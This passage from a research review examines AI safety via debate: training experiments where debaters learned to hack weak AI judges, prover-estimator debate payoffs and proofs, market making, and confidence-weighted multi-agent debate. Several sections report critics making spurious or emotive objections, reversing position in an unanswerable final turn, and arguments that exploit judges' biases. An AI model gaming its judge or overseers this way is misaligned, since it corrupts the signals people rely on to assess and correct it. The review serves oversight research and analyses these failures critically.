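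The two-point gain is less certain. It comes from four training runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

#### What the debaters learned

The reward mattered more than the debaters' instructions. Versions of Bob told to attack every solution ended up behaving just like the usual version, which was supposed to confirm correct solutions. Late in training, Bob often identified real gaps in the working but also quibbled over the wording of the problems.

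Rewarding wins could also remove bad behaviour. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, her accuracy started much lower but recovered to a similar peak. They suggest that she could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a deliberate mistake. This was a mild test, since a model that follows one bad instruction is probably easier to correct than one that learned dishonest habits in earlier training.

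Kenton and colleagues based Bob's rewards on the correct answers to test whether Bob could have been more helpful. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when the task also required convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent, or too resistant to changing its verdict, for honest criticism to increase Bob's reward.

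Tricks may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap was smaller for the model trained on the judge's verdicts, perhaps because the same trick can work on many problems that need different mathematics.

Other changes of format didn't help. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions, rather than asking about one, sped up judge hacking. Making Alice divide her solution into short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the decline steeper.

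### Better solutions but worse verdicts

In July 2026 another team reported a similar experiment with easier mathematics problems. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the weaker of the two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. Kenton and colleagues discuss the experiment because the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

With this judge, training with a critic produced more accurate solutions than training without one, though less accurate solutions than training on the known answers. But in a four-turn version, where the critic also spoke last, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It sometimes appeared to agree at first, then changed its position in the final turn, when the proposer couldn't reply.

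Accuracy can still rise when verdicts are this bad, because training compares the rewards of different attempts. If the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions but 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average. The training signal disappears only if the critic makes the two rates equal. A developer who cares only about the quality of the proposals might therefore tolerate a dishonest critic, but would be relying on the judge to keep accepting correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

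The published curves came from one random seed, so another run might look different. Kenton and colleagues also note that the model had almost mastered these problems before training, which they think is why the team made the task harder by limiting each response to 768 tokens (fragments of text). The problems, models and limits all differed from those in the DeepMind study, so the number of turns alone can't explain why one judge held up better than the other.

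### Choosing the best of many attempts

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated their effect by selecting from a large pool of responses. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost around $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged the combinations.

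The researchers could calculate what would happen if a proposer made *n* attempts and kept the one the judge liked best. If the 50 solutions are ranked from 1 (worst score) to 50 (best score), the chance of keeping the solution with rank *r* is

(*r*/50)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/50)ⁿ.

The top solution's chance is 2% when *n* is 1 and 18% when *n* is 10. The critic can similarly keep the critique that most lowers the judge's opinion of the solution.

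The benefit of extra turns depended on the task:

- On programming problems, selecting solutions with no critic raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. A critique removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further.
- On visual logic puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. A rebuttal brought a further gain.
- On formal proofs, a critique reduced judge hacking, but adding a rebuttal lowered accuracy.

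More text can't explain the gains on the first two tasks. There, the proposer did worse with extra room to reason, equal to the length of the longest debate, than it did with debate. On the proofs, the extra reasoning helped more than debate did.

Choosing the strongest critiques and rebuttals brought no clear gain over using ordinary ones. In a follow-up posted in the comments, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, but picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Using many critiques may therefore help mainly by making the score steadier.

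One programming example also raises a doubt about what selection rewards. The program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point in a network. When the walk starts at the middle of three points in a row, it reaches one end in one step and needs four more on average to reach the other. The correct answer is therefore 5, but the program's formula gives 6.

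A weak critique also gave a sum of 6, with the conclusion that the formula happened to be right in this case, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A strong critique gave a sum of 4, with the conclusion that the formula was wrong, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but both sums were wrong. The judge reached the right verdict because of a mistaken calculation, and the same confident mistake might have led it to reject a correct formula.

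### Judges that check and judges that follow

The DeepMind judge responded poorly to honest criticism, and some judges may be too weak to benefit from a critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that, with no training, debate scored higher than open consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks in coding, logic and mathematics. Ethan Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability, which varies with the task.

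That level isn't simply the judge's skill at solving the problems. In the earlier paper by Elasky and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone but benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the coding problems and didn't. The difference seems to be how the judge handles a critique. In debates where the judge reached the right verdict, the three judges that benefited had checked the arguments for themselves at least 91% of the time. The figure for gpt-oss-20B fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, where it mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

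Even the better judges may rely heavily on the critic. For one pair of Qwen models that benefited from debate, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Those latter cases were probably harder, which explains some of the gap. But if a judge mostly follows the critic, its accuracy before training depends on the critic's honesty, and rewarding the critic for winning could remove that honesty.

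Before training, the critic led judges in the earlier paper's three successful pairings to endorse 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, with little change in how many right ones they rejected. A developer would want this effect, because endorsing a wrong solution during training rewards the faulty reasoning and so does more harm than rejecting a right one.

A commenter on the post objected that letting the critic agree with the proposer makes the format closer to a grading aid than to an adversarial debate. The commenter also worried that the scoring method favoured debate, because it penalises a judge who agrees with nearly everything. Elasky agreed that the format wasn't adversarial, but answered the worry about scoring with plain accuracy figures, which rose by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in the same five combinations.

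### Which effects come from the format

| Experiment | Evidence the judge sees | Turns | Opponent's role | Pressure to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | Only quotations from the story | Two per debater, at the same time | Defends an assigned answer | Training |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | The whole problem | Solution, critique and sometimes a rebuttal | Earns more when the judge rejects the solution | Training |
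| July 2026 experiment | The whole problem | Two or four | Earns more when the judge rejects the solution | Training |
| Arcadia Alignment | The whole problem | Up to three | May not concede | Selection |
| Elasky and colleagues | The whole problem | Solution, critic's position and two rounds of speeches | May agree | None |

The strongest evidence about format concerns the presence of a critic, because several of these experiments compared the same models and judge with and without one. The measured benefit still depends on the baseline. In the mathematics tests in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 when a consultant defended its own solution, and 0.750 when it read the solution with no defence. In these tests, debate removed the harm done by one-sided advocacy but did no better than showing the judge the solution alone.

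In DeepMind's preliminary runs, the critic won almost every debate when it had no word limit, while limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept training stable. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training normally leads to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. But a limit that keeps Bob from overwhelming the judge with length can also leave him too little room to explain a subtle error.

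The effect of rebuttals varied across experiments. They made no difference for Elasky and colleagues, helped on two of Arcadia Alignment's three tasks, and seemed to help the weakened judge in the DeepMind study. The critic's role may explain the difference. Critics in the last two experiments had reason to attack good solutions, which gave the proposer false objections to answer, whereas Elasky and colleagues' critics could agree with the proposer. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the critic's role.

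Results also conflict on whether training the critic helps. Arcadia Alignment found an ordinary, fixed critic almost as useful as a carefully selected one, but in the preliminary DeepMind runs a fixed critic worked no better than no critic. The difference may come from how strongly the proposer was optimized. A proposer can learn to exploit what a fixed critic overlooks during a long training run, but is unlikely to discover it by picking from ten attempts. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that training the critic may start to matter only when the proposer is optimized more strongly.

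Elasky has proposed a reward that would give critics a reason to concede. If the debaters disagree, the winner gains and the loser loses. If they agree, neither gains, and both lose if they are wrong. If each stake is one point, a critic with probability *p* of winning expects *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points from objecting. If it is sure the solution is right, it expects 0 from agreeing, so it should object only when *p* is above 0.5. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the solution is wrong, it loses 0.4 points on average by agreeing, so objecting is better whenever *p* is above 0.3. Under the DeepMind reward, the critic never gains by agreeing. The proposed rule still rewards a false objection that is likely to fool the judge, and it requires someone to recognise when both debaters are wrong. Elasky and colleagues plan to try it in training.

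### Human judges and questions without an answer key

The tasks in these experiments had answers that the researchers could check. All the judges were AI models, and people may respond differently. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate made human judges more accurate but had mixed effects on AI judges. The debaters in those experiments had not been trained to win.

Human judges also have weaknesses that debaters could learn to exploit through training. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, researchers used AI models to write debates about detective stories, then altered one side's style, for example by adding jargon or unnecessary length. The altered side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. The verdicts of 369 people moved an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the altered side. The researchers had kept only alterations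 that moved at least one of six AI judges toward that side and none away from it, so light selection for what swayed AI judges produced arguments that also swayed people.

Human judges may not take part in training at this scale. In their post, Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to supply the rewards, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. People would write the debate rules and audit the results.

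Auditing is harder when a question has no agreed answer. In the mathematics experiments, the researchers could use the answer key to see that Alice's accuracy was falling while her reward rose. On a question of policy or literary quality, they would see only the rising reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful model's verdicts in place of an answer key. That would expose tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not errors that both models make.

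## Debates in which claims carry probabilities

A model rewarded only for winning a debate has no incentive to express uncertainty. One possible remedy is to have models assign a probability to each claim and reward them for accurate probabilities, so that they can present a claim that is 70% likely as 70% likely.

The obstacle is calculating the reward. A strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities only if someone later learns whether the claim was true. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain can be scored the next day, but developers want to use debate for questions whose answers nobody will find out.

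Scoring the models against the judge's verdict would train them to predict the judge. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 30% likely, but the judge would accept it 80% of the time. Against the verdict, a forecast of 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, while a forecast of 30% has a worse expected score of 0.41.

Any debate in which claims carry probabilities needs a substitute for the known answer. Prover-estimator debate checks a model's probabilities against one another and asks the judge about one small claim at the end. Market making uses the judge's final belief as the target. Experiments on confidence in multi-agent debate use practice questions with known answers.

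### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* for obfuscated arguments, where both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it. The honest debater only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong, rather than where the flaw is, as earlier recursive debates required.

In code review, for example, a reviewer may be unable to find a bug in one enormous function but can still say that there probably is one. The programmer then has to supply evidence, such as tests, that a bug is unlikely.

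The prover, Alice, makes the argument, and the estimator, Bob, supplies the probabilities:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true. Bob states the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's number is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. He also says how they go together, for example whether two of them are likely to fail at the same time.
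4. A check compares Bob's earlier number with the probability that his new numbers imply for the same claim. Alice gains if the two differ in the direction she predicted and loses if they differ in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. At the last level, the judge decides whether the current claim is true. Alice gains or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's number.

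Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the original recursive debate, the opponent chose which part to attack, but here Alice chooses, because she is the one claiming that Bob made a mistake.

Alice's payoff from each check is

stake × direction × (new value − Bob's earlier number),

where the direction is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The new value is the probability implied by Bob's numbers for the subclaims or, at the last level, the judge's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false). Alice also receives a small opening payment, whose expected size is larger the more Bob's first number agrees with her answer.

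The last stake is 1, and each stake is *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) times the one before it. With one level of subclaims and *ρ* = 2, the opening payment is at most 1/4, the stake on the consistency check is 1/2 and the stake on the judge's verdict is 1. The stakes have to grow so that Bob's gain from lying at the start can't make up for his loss if he is caught late in the debate.

### An example with four subclaims

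Suppose Alice says that a new alloy resists corrosion and cites four laboratory reports. The claim is true if at least three of the reports are reliable. In the sound case, all four reports are reliable.

If Bob is honest, he assigns every claim a probability of 100%. Alice then receives only the opening payment of 0.25, because his probabilities contain no mistakes.

Now suppose Bob says that the claim is only 20% likely. The opening payment falls to 0.05 on average (0.25 × 0.2), and Alice says that his number is too low. Bob can then continue the lie or abandon it:

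- To continue it, he has to give the reports probabilities that fit his 20%. The smallest lie that works is an 80% chance that exactly two reports, which could be any two, are unreliable. Each report then has a 60% chance of being reliable (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). His numbers are consistent, but Alice picks any report and says that 60% is too low. The judge finds the report reliable, and she gains 0.40.
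- To abandon it, he puts 100% on each report. That implies that the main claim is certain, which contradicts his 20%. Alice gains 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.40 on the consistency check.

In the obfuscated case, the alloy corrodes, and both debaters already know this from a simple test. Alice still claims that it resists corrosion. Two of her four reports are unreliable, but neither debater can tell which two. Bob assigns 0% to the main claim and 50% to each report, and adds that exactly two are unreliable. His numbers are consistent. When Alice picks a report, she doesn't know whether 50% is too high or too low, so she is equally likely to gain or lose 0.5.

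| Case | Opening payment | Consistency check | Judge's verdict | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claim, honest Bob | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| True claim, Bob keeps lying | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| True claim, Bob stops lying | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| False claim with hidden flaws, honest Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bob loses 0.20 by lying about the true claim, whichever way he does it. Alice earns nothing by defending the false claim, though she would earn 0.25 by admitting it was false. Nobody has to find the unreliable reports, and the judge has to check only one report.

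The last row holds only if Alice knows no more than Bob. If she knew that a particular report was unreliable and Bob didn't, she could pick it, say that 50% was too high and gain 0.5, twice what she would get by being honest. When a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post about the protocol, asked about this situation, Irving replied that the protocol works only if Bob knows what Alice knows, for example because they are copies of one model and Bob can see her reasoning. If Alice is a stronger model, the guarantee fails.

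### What the theorems promise

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for a debate with *d* levels. The first, completeness, is that if Alice answers correctly, knows the answer to each subclaim and has a sufficiently robust argument, she earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, however clever Bob is. In the example, this minimum is 1/2² = 0.25.

The second result, soundness, covers every other Alice. For any strategy she adopts, there is a Bob, not too much larger than she is, who limits her average payoff over many questions to

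(share of questions she answers correctly) ÷ *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where *η* (eta) is an error that shrinks as Bob does more computation. If Alice lied on a fifth of the questions in the example, she could earn at most 0.20 plus this error, compared with 0.25 for honesty. The result holds even if her argument is fragile or obfuscated. It doesn't say that the judge catches every lie, only that lying doesn't pay on average.

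Alice should therefore be honest if training settles at a point where Bob responds well to her and she chooses her strategy knowing that he will. According to the proof, if each of the two requirements on Alice's arguments fails on at most 1% of questions, she answers fewer than 5% of the questions incorrectly.

The soundness result also suggests a way to monitor training without an answer key. If Alice's average payoff is 0.20 when honesty would earn 0.25, she has to be right on about 80% of the questions. But the formula assumes that Bob plays well. In the table, Alice earned 0.45 against a bad Bob, so a high payoff could also mean that Bob is making mistakes.

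#### How the proof finds a good Bob

Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice can't tell, on average, which way they are wrong. He doesn't need to know whether each subclaim is true. The proof starts with a Bob who treats every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice has a way to predict his errors, the proof adjusts his probabilities so that method no longer works. It then shows that only a limited number of adjustments are needed.

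However, each adjustment compares Bob's numbers with the correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure, because finding those answers would take exponential computation. The proof therefore shows that a good Bob exists, but developers have to hope that ordinary training on the payoffs produces one.

He may also be large. The bound on his size grows with

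*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² ÷ *η*²,

where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level and *n* is the length of the question. Going from four subclaims to ten multiplies this by about 655,000, so Alice has to split her argument into a few parts at a time. The error *η* must also be small compared with the reward for honesty. Suppose there are five levels of four subclaims, *ρ* is 2, and the developer wants to detect an Alice who lies on a tenth of the questions. The reward for honesty is 1/64, so *η* has to be below 1/640. The formula then gives about 170 billion steps for each unit of the question's length, leaving out a constant factor. This is an upper limit, and a trained model might need far less. But when Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's, they mean comparable in the sense used in complexity theory, which allows for large multiples.

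### Stable and fragile arguments

The factor *ρ* limits how fragile Alice's argument can be. An argument is *ρ*-stable if an error of a given size in the probabilities of the subclaims can cause an error at most *ρ* times as large in the probability of the main claim. When all *n* subclaims are in fact true and the main claim needs at least *k* of them, the smallest *ρ* that works is

*n* ÷ (*n* − *k* + 1).

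The alloy argument needs three reports out of four, so *ρ* = 4 ÷ 2 = 2. If it needed only two, *ρ* would be 4/3, and if it needed all four, *ρ* would be 4.

The main theorem in the paper's first version, from June 2025, was wrong because of how that version defined stability. The definition limited the errors in Bob's conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to earlier ones. Three of the authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the mistake and corrected it in the version of July 2026. The definition now limits the errors in the marginal probabilities, meaning the overall chance that each subclaim is true.

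In the alloy example, suppose all four reports are reliable, but Bob gives each a 10% chance of being unreliable. If he treats the reports as independent, the chance that two or more are unreliable is only 5.2%, so he has to give the main claim a probability of about 95%. But he could say that there is a 20% chance that exactly two reports are unreliable and an 80% chance that all four are reliable. Each report still has a 10% chance of being unreliable, yet the main claim is now only 80% likely.

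In the second pattern, if the first report is unreliable, each of the others has a one in three chance of being unreliable too. That is a large conditional error, so the original definition excluded such patterns. But Alice can challenge only the overall 10%, so a dishonest Bob could use linked errors to make a big lie look small. Brown-Cohen and Irving's post on the first version used almost the same figures to explain stability, with an example in which 90% on each subclaim should give, say, 95% on the main claim. Under the corrected definition, an argument can be acceptable even if errors grow from one level to the next, but the protocol has to allow for that growth when setting the stakes.

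#### What happens to a fragile true argument

Suppose a true claim needs all four of its subclaims to be true, and each of these needs all four of its own. A developer has set the stakes for *ρ* = 2, so with two levels the opening payment is at most 1/8. Bob says the claim is certainly false because exactly one subclaim is wrong, but he can't say which, so he gives each a 75% probability of being true. When Alice picks one, he spreads its 25% chance of error over its four parts in the same way, giving each 93.75%, so his probabilities are consistent at both levels.

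At the end, Alice says that 93.75% is too low, the judge agrees, and she earns 0.0625. She would have earned at least 0.125 if she had agreed with Bob that the true claim was false, so the protocol gives her an incentive to abandon a correct argument.

The developer could prevent this by setting *ρ* to 4 instead of 2, but with five levels, that would cut the reward for honesty from 1/64 to 1/4,096. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that it takes on the order of *ρ*^*d* debates to get a useful training signal, or about 32 when *ρ* is 2 and about 1,024 when it is 4. Picking branches at random in a five-level tree with four branches at each split would also take about 1,024 debates to find a single flaw, so the protocol needs about as many debates as random search when an argument needs every part.

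Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback. Like Li and colleagues, they distrust fragile arguments that rest on fuzzy judgements, and they say the protocol can't distinguish a true fragile argument from a false one. Alice needs only one stable argument for each claim, so training should steer her toward arguments with independent lines of evidence. For mathematical subclaims, where every step is necessary, they suggest having a computer check a formal proof.

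Beth Barnes, who with Christiano first reported the problem of obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work in the comments on the post but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. The original question was how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't answer it. Barnes said the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 account. She would prefer one that could identify when the debaters would know where any flaw in an argument was, and accept long, fragile arguments in those cases.

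Her criticism seems right, but it concerns usefulness more than safety. If a question had only fragile arguments, a developer using the protocol would fail to reward the right answer, but wouldn't reward an obfuscated wrong one either. How much this matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Barnes also thought that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had looked for independent evidence.

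Judges may find it hard to recognise independent evidence. For example, a judge might not notice that four reports all rely on one faulty instrument and so amount to one piece of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving list this as an open problem.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if the judge had a consistent bias, such as disbelieving any claim that sounds negative. Suppose Bob correctly gives such a claim a 90% probability, and Alice steers the debate to it. She says 90% is too high, the judge wrongly rejects the claim, and she gains 0.9. If Bob lowers his probability to match the judge's bias, it may become inconsistent with his other probabilities, and Alice can gain from the inconsistency instead. Irving agreed that systematic human error is a big issue for the protocol. The consistency checks reduce how often the judge has to decide, but the largest stake still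 depends on the judge's verdict.

### The first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the prover and the estimator. They used questions from QuALITY, the collection of long stories used in several earlier debate experiments. The two models were separate copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and later runs used versions with 3 billion and 8 billion. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. Larger commercial models judged the final subclaims by majority vote over several checks.

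Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. Guan and Hou followed this advice by updating the estimator in every round of training and the prover in every fifth round.

Neither model clearly learned its role:

- The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. In a sample debate it put close to 50% on every subclaim, even though it could read the story.
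- The prover stayed almost identical to the model it started from. Its average reward was mostly negative with the smallest model and near zero with the larger ones.
- The subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, so an answer about the last subclaim said little about the original question.

These problems probably made one another worse. Irrelevant subclaims are hard to judge, so the labels are noisy, which makes it harder for the estimator to learn. The prover then has little consistent behavior to exploit, because the estimator is erratic.

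Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the theory. They conclude that the failure is structural, in that an equilibrium can exist in theory without ordinary training being able to reach it, and that small models aren't the main reason. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. They list small models, shallow debates and too little computing power among their limitations, and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 rounds. A run of 100 rounds gave the prover only 20 updates, so it isn't surprising that it hardly changed. A prover that changed so little can't have learned much, although Guan and Hou write in the abstract that models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses.

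The experiment also left out the most important part of the protocol. Guan and Hou trained the estimator directly on the Brier score, using the commercial models' labels for the subclaims. In the original protocol, nobody labels the subclaims, and Bob learns only from the consistency checks and the judge's final verdict. The estimator therefore had an easier task in the experiment, because it had a substitute for the truth throughout. That it still failed is discouraging for small models, but it is little evidence of whether the consistency checks work.

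It also didn't test the protocol's main purpose, because none of the questions had a deliberately obfuscated argument. Guan and Hou suggest a different order. They would first make sure that the labels are reliable and the subclaims relevant, then train the estimator alone until it is calibrated, and only then train the two models together and test them on hidden flaws. This seems sensible, since a prover can't learn to find an estimator's errors if its estimates are all close to guesses.

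### Market making

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed a different game, in which nobody defends a fixed answer. One model predicts what a human judge will eventually believe, and an adversary tries to change the prediction. For a yes-or-no question, the game works like this:

1. The predictor states the probability that the judge will give to "yes" at the end.
2. The adversary writes an argument intended to move that prediction as far as possible, in either direction.
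3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new prediction.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the prediction stops changing.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and states a final probability.

The predictor's reward depends on how close each prediction was to the judge's final belief, and the adversary's depends on how far it moved the prediction. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

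The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. The predictor sets the price, and the adversary is a trader who profits by releasing information that moves it. If the price stays stable while such a trader is trying to move it, it should already reflect every argument that could matter.

Suppose the question is whether a new type of bridge will last fifty years, and the predictor starts at 50%. The adversary cites good test results, and the prediction rises to 85%. The adversary can now gain more by arguing the other way, so it mentions a crack, and the prediction falls to 60%. No further argument changes the prediction, and the judge also ends at 60% after reading both arguments. With enough training, the predictor should start at 60%, because it will have learned to account for both arguments before the adversary makes them.

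This removes the incentive against nuance described earlier. The predictor does best by saying 60% if the judge will end at 60%, and the adversary gains by revealing the weaknesses in its own previous argument. The adversary may gain nothing by lying, because the predictor has no reason to change its probability in response to a lie that the adversary's next argument will expose. Hubinger would also let the adversary cross-examine an earlier copy of itself, to make lies easier to expose.

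#### What the predictor learns to predict

Even an honest predictor can give a probability that is a poor guide to the truth, because it is predicting what the judge will believe. If a false argument would leave the judge 80% sure of a wrong answer, and no counterargument would change that, the best prediction is 80%. Hubinger accepts that market making shares this weakness with debate. In prover-estimator debate, the judge decides only one small claim at the end, which may be easier to get right than the whole question.

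Hubinger argues that market making should come closer than debate to what a person would believe after full reflection, because the adversary can raise any convincing argument, not just those for two chosen answers. A commenter replied that market making gives the judge far more work. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. In a debate, the debaters halve the disputed part each round, so after ten rounds the judge has only one addition to check. Market making has no opponent to confirm the undisputed parts, so the judge would have to go through all 1,023 additions.

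Hubinger's revised procedure lets the adversary query the predictor on other questions. The adversary could then quote the predictor's predictions for the two halves of the list, so the judge would only have to add two numbers. But the judge would have to trust numbers that nobody has checked in that debate, and early in training they may well be wrong.

The adversary must also optimize only for its next reward, a property called myopia. An adversary that plans ahead could release its information in small pieces to earn more in total. Hubinger regards the myopia requirement as an advantage over debate. A debater has to plan across several turns, so a developer would need to check that its plans stop at the end of the debate. In market making, any planning beyond the current step is a warning sign, so violations may be easier to detect. Developers still don't have a reliable test for myopia.

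The game may also never settle into stable strategies. Once the predictor immediately gives the judge's final belief, no argument changes that belief, so the adversary gets no reward. An adversary that chose its arguments at random could do better, because the predictor wouldn't know which ones the judge would read.

#### Tests without training

Holmes's 2024 course project, *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, used openly available language models for the two roles but didn't implement the training. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger test, also without the training. The same model played both roles and made at most ten predictions on each question. The questions covered common misconceptions, everyday knowledge and moral judgements, and each had two possible answers.

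Gho and colleagues found that the change in accuracy from the predictor's first answer to its last varied widely between models. Qwen3 8B gained between 11 and 18 percentage points on all five question sets, while OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, became less accurate on four of the five. On questions about justice, the GPT and Llama models lost about one point on average, and the Qwen models gained ten.

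This experiment had no judge. The predictor gave its own opinion and then revised it after hearing objections, so the test can't show whether predicting a judge's final belief leads to the truth. Gho and colleagues also didn't reward the models for accurate predictions or successful arguments. Some of the improvement may have come from giving the model more opportunities to think, since its revised answer was compared with its first.

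Their stopping rule was also loose. The game ended when the last three predictions were within 0.2 of one another. Predictions of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 would end it even though the answer had changed from "no" to "yes". Gho and colleagues assumed that both models would act in good faith. They note that they didn't test deceptive adversaries, which are the main reason for having the game.

### Confidence in multi-agent debate

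Most experiments on stated confidence use multi-agent debate, which has no outside judge. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025), two models exchanged arguments, answers and confidence levels from 0 to 100. GPT-4o mini debated either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4. If the two still disagreed at the end, the system used the more confident model's answer.

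Models are often overconfident, some more than others, so Lin and Hooi also tried adjusting the models' confidence scores. They measured how often each model was right at each level of confidence, using a separate set of questions with known answers.

On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 scored 80.5% when they didn't state their confidence. They scored 80.1% when they stated confidence calculated from the probabilities they gave to the words of their answers, and 83.5% when that confidence was adjusted. When the models disagreed in the first round and had different confidence levels, the correct model was the more confident one 61% of the time before adjustment and 67% after it. In the second round, after the models had argued, these figures fell to 27% and 58%.

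Adjustment made less difference when the models expressed their confidence in words. On the same questions, the pair scored 82.9% with unadjusted statements and 83.4% with adjusted ones.

Part of the overall improvement probably came from how the system settled disagreements, since without confidence levels it chose between two conflicting answers at random. But individual models also became more accurate, so this can't explain all of the improvement. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama's own final answers were right 69.3% of the time without confidence levels and about 75% with them. On one set of hard arithmetic problems, however, Phi-4 scored 76.0% alone, better than any version of the debate.

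Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, give a mathematical reason why confidence might help. Their starting model has identical agents that give equal weight to every answer they hear. If each agent has a 60% chance of being right before the discussion, its expected chance afterwards is still 60%. Some discussions move agents toward the truth and others move them away from it, and these cancel out on average.

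Weighting answers by confidence can break this balance. Suppose five agents are right and five are wrong. With equal weights, the correct answer has half the support. If the agents who are right state a confidence of 8 out of 10 and the others state 4, the correct answer has two-thirds of the weighted support (40 out of 60). If everyone states 10, its share is still half, and if the agents who are wrong are more confident, its share is less than half. Weighting therefore helps only if the agents who are right are more confident than those who are wrong.

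Zhu and colleagues trained models to state calibrated confidence and to take other models' confidence into account. They also started each discussion with a more varied set of answers, so that at least one was more likely to be correct. These methods did better than ordinary multi-agent debate and simple majority voting on six sets of questions.

Both studies needed known answers, which Lin and Hooi used to adjust the confidence levels and Zhu and colleagues used to calculate the training reward. A developer could calibrate debaters on questions with known answers and then have them debate harder ones, but the calibration might not carry over. Lin and Hooi warn that their adjustments may need refitting when the questions change.

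A judged debate also gives the models a different incentive. The models in these studies worked together to find the right answer, so an honest "40%" helped them. If a weak judge gave more weight to confident debaters, a debater rewarded for winning would report "100%" regardless of its actual confidence. Even untrained debaters bet too high on their own chances of winning.

Stated confidence is therefore more likely to help a judge if the debater can't choose it freely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest taking several samples from a model, or reading the probability it gives to the word "true" or "false", instead of asking how sure it is. This makes it harder for the model to exaggerate its confidence in a single debate, but training over many debates could shift those probabilities if higher ones helped the model win. Prover-estimator debate avoids this by making Bob lose when his probabilities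 are predictably too high or too low, but nobody has yet trained models on that reward as the theory describes it.
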